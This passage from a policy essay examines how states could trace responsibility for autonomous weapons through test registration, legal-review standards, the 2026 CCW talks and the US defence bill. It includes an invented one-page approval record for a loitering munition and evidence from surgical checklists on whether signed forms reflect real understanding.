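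Publishing test results would help families and journalists trace responsibility, but it could also help an enemy. Armed forces could adapt a practice from medicine at little cost. Since 2005, leading medical journals have generally required researchers to register clinical trials before enrolling patients, which makes it harder to conceal a trial that went badly. A defence ministry could give its auditors a sealed list of planned tests. If dust trials were on the list but missing from the final report, the auditors would know to ask why, and the public would not need to see either document.

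A common international standard for legal reviews would let outsiders compare one state's review with another's. Minor warns that without shared rules, states may interpret the law narrowly and reach inconsistent results, which could let unacceptable weapons into service. A standard would be especially useful to states that buy weapons abroad. According to UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, a SIPRI event in March 2026 presented procurement as the phase in which reviews and assurance take place and states specify how people and machines will interact. A buyer could therefore write the standard into the purchase contract and withhold payment until the seller supplied the weapon's error rates.

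Many states lack the lawyers and engineers to apply such a standard, and Minor notes that wider reviews would require much new capacity. Governments might also agree only on a list of documents, since that is easier than agreeing on an acceptable error rate. Outsiders could then confirm that a review existed, but not whether the reviewer understood what they were reviewing.

### Where the rules stand

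Countries negotiate on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Its expert group adopted a report on these weapons on September 4, 2026, after three years of talks. The group developed the report's elements from a draft it had been revising since 2024.

Under the December 2025 version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states "should" conduct legal reviews, test weapons in realistic simulations, train commanders and operators, and take measures against automation bias. They should also review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or attacks targets. The wording on accountability was stronger. States "must" ensure individual accountability for how they use these weapons and have effective internal mechanisms to investigate incidents that may involve violations of humanitarian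 law.

Under this draft, a state "must" hold individuals accountable but only "should" make sure that they understood the weapon. This difference matters for tracing responsibility because a government that did only the first would produce moral crumple zones. The draft also encouraged states to exchange review practices voluntarily, but it did not call for a written record of who had understood what.

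The group changed the text before adopting it. Its chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the result that September and said that it included measures on responsibility and accountability and a requirement that the use and effects of these weapons "can be understood". That phrase is close to the weak reading of the tracing condition, which requires only that somebody could have understood. Austria complained at the same United Nations meeting that the group had deleted important paragraphs and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also found that the report did not fully reflect the progress made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

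It is not yet settled whether any of this will bind states. In *Box IV* (2026), Stop Killer Robots asked the group to delete "in addition to their legal obligations" from the passage on reviews, testing and training, because it wanted these measures to become legal requirements themselves. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey took the opposite position, that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards.

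On November 21, 2026, the parties gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument, but postponed deciding whether it would be legally binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia considers existing law sufficient. It also reports that campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. A single state can block a binding instrument under the consensus rule. The ICRC had urged states to start negotiating binding rules in 2027.

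American legislators could act sooner. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 to approve its version of the 2027 defence authorisation bill. The bill included an amendment from Senator Mark Kelly that would turn Directive 3000.09 into law (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). If it became law, the Pentagon could no longer abolish the senior review just by rewriting its own policy.

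According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's text would also set criteria for verification, validation and testing. It would require weapons to record the data and logic they used to select targets, and the Pentagon to maintain a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository could be the most useful part for tracing responsibility. If three units each reported a munition behaving unexpectedly, none of them might see a pattern, but an engineer who read all three reports could, and could reopen the approval before a fourth incident.

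Records of how targets were selected would cover failures that reviewers cannot foresee when they approve a weapon. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer describe an attack on a school in Iran that killed 175 people, mostly young girls. The technology scholar Kevin Baker argued that Maven, a system that helps the US military identify targets, selected the school because of old information. The school had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016. Maven is not an autonomous weapon, but if Baker is right, the mistake was that people had failed to update a database, and even a perfect test report on the software would not have led investigators to them.

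None of this was law in early December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a December 8 text of the bill, provides for a joint explanatory statement, which usually accompanies a compromise between the two chambers. Its title on research and testing has sections on a test and evaluation repository, regional test hubs and the operational test office's annual reports, but no section heading there mentions the committee's rules for autonomous weapons. The rules could appear elsewhere in the bill.

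### One page for a loitering munition

Most of these proposals could fit on a single page. The following approval record is invented, and its upper limits are at 95% confidence.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Weapon | Loitering munition with recognition software version 4.2 |
| Permitted use | Against tanks and tracked troop carriers in open desert, within 5 km of a chosen point, for up to 20 minutes |
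| Tested in clear air | Marked none of 300 civilian vehicles as targets; the true rate could be as high as 1% |
| Tested in blowing dust | Marked 9 of 60 buses as targets (15%); the true rate could be as high as 25% |
| Not tested | Smoke, snow, towns, jammed radio links, disguised military vehicles |
| Restriction | No launch in blowing dust unless observers confirm that no buses are in the area |
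| Remaining risk | In clear air, up to about 98 attacks on civilian vehicles in 2,000 launches, if each munition meets five such vehicles |
| Who accepted it | The general commanding the division, after an hour with the chief tester; her questions and the answers are attached |
| What triggers a new review | Retrained software, use in untested conditions, a new enemy disguise, any attack on a civilian vehicle, or the passing of 12 months |
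| Who has received it | Each commander and operator, who must explain the restriction and the untested conditions in their own words before signing |

The entry on remaining risk matters because even a 1% risk per vehicle adds up when a munition passes several vehicles in one flight. If it passes five, and the risk is independent for each, the chance that it attacks one of them is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 4.9%. Over 2,000 launches, that comes to about 98 attacks, assuming the munition does not find a real target first. The general may find 98 unacceptable and ask for more evidence. With 2,995 clean encounters instead of 300, the upper limit would fall from 98 attacks to about 10, so she can decide whether that reduction justifies roughly ten times as much testing.

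Suppose the munition then destroys a bus. If it was used in dust and nobody had checked for buses, responsibility traces to the commander who ignored the restriction. If it was used in clear air, as permitted, responsibility traces to the general, who had accepted that risk in writing. If the munition was running software version 4.3, investigators would ask who installed it without a new review. If the dust trials had found the problem but the page left it out, the chief tester would have to explain why.

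A page this short has to leave things out, and its author could leave out something important. The page should therefore refer to the full assurance case so that an investigator can compare the two.

### Would anyone understand more?

A government could adopt all of these reforms and only become better at finding people to blame. The general might sign just because the form requires it, and the operator might memorise the restriction without understanding it. After a strike, investigators would have a name and proof of receipt from the page, even though nobody had understood the munition any better than before. The reforms could even leave the operator worse off by making it harder to plead ignorance.

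Surgery provides some evidence that this can happen. Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a safety checklist in eight hospitals around the world, and the death rate after operations fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied 101 hospitals in Ontario, Canada, after the province had pushed them to adopt such checklists. The death rate there fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could have been due to chance. The Ontario hospitals had less room to improve, and neither study assigned hospitals to use the checklist at random. Still, the Ontario hospitals reported near-universal use of the checklist, so completed forms were poor evidence that surgical teams had changed how they worked.

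Being answerable can make people think harder, under the right conditions. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on this in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). People thought more carefully and self-critically when they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would have to justify it to a well-informed audience whose views they didn't know. It also helped if the audience cared about how they reached the decision, not only how it turned out. People who learned that they were accountable after making up their minds tended to defend what they had already decided.

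Most of those experiments tested ordinary judgements in a laboratory, so their results may not apply to a general in wartime, but they suggest how to design the record. The general should know that she will be responsible for the risk before she sees the results, and the chief tester should question her as well as brief her. The operator should have to decide whether to launch in a simulated dust storm, because that is harder to fake than reciting a restriction. This takes senior people's time, so a ministry in a hurry will be tempted to keep the signature and drop the meeting, and if it does, the objection is correct.
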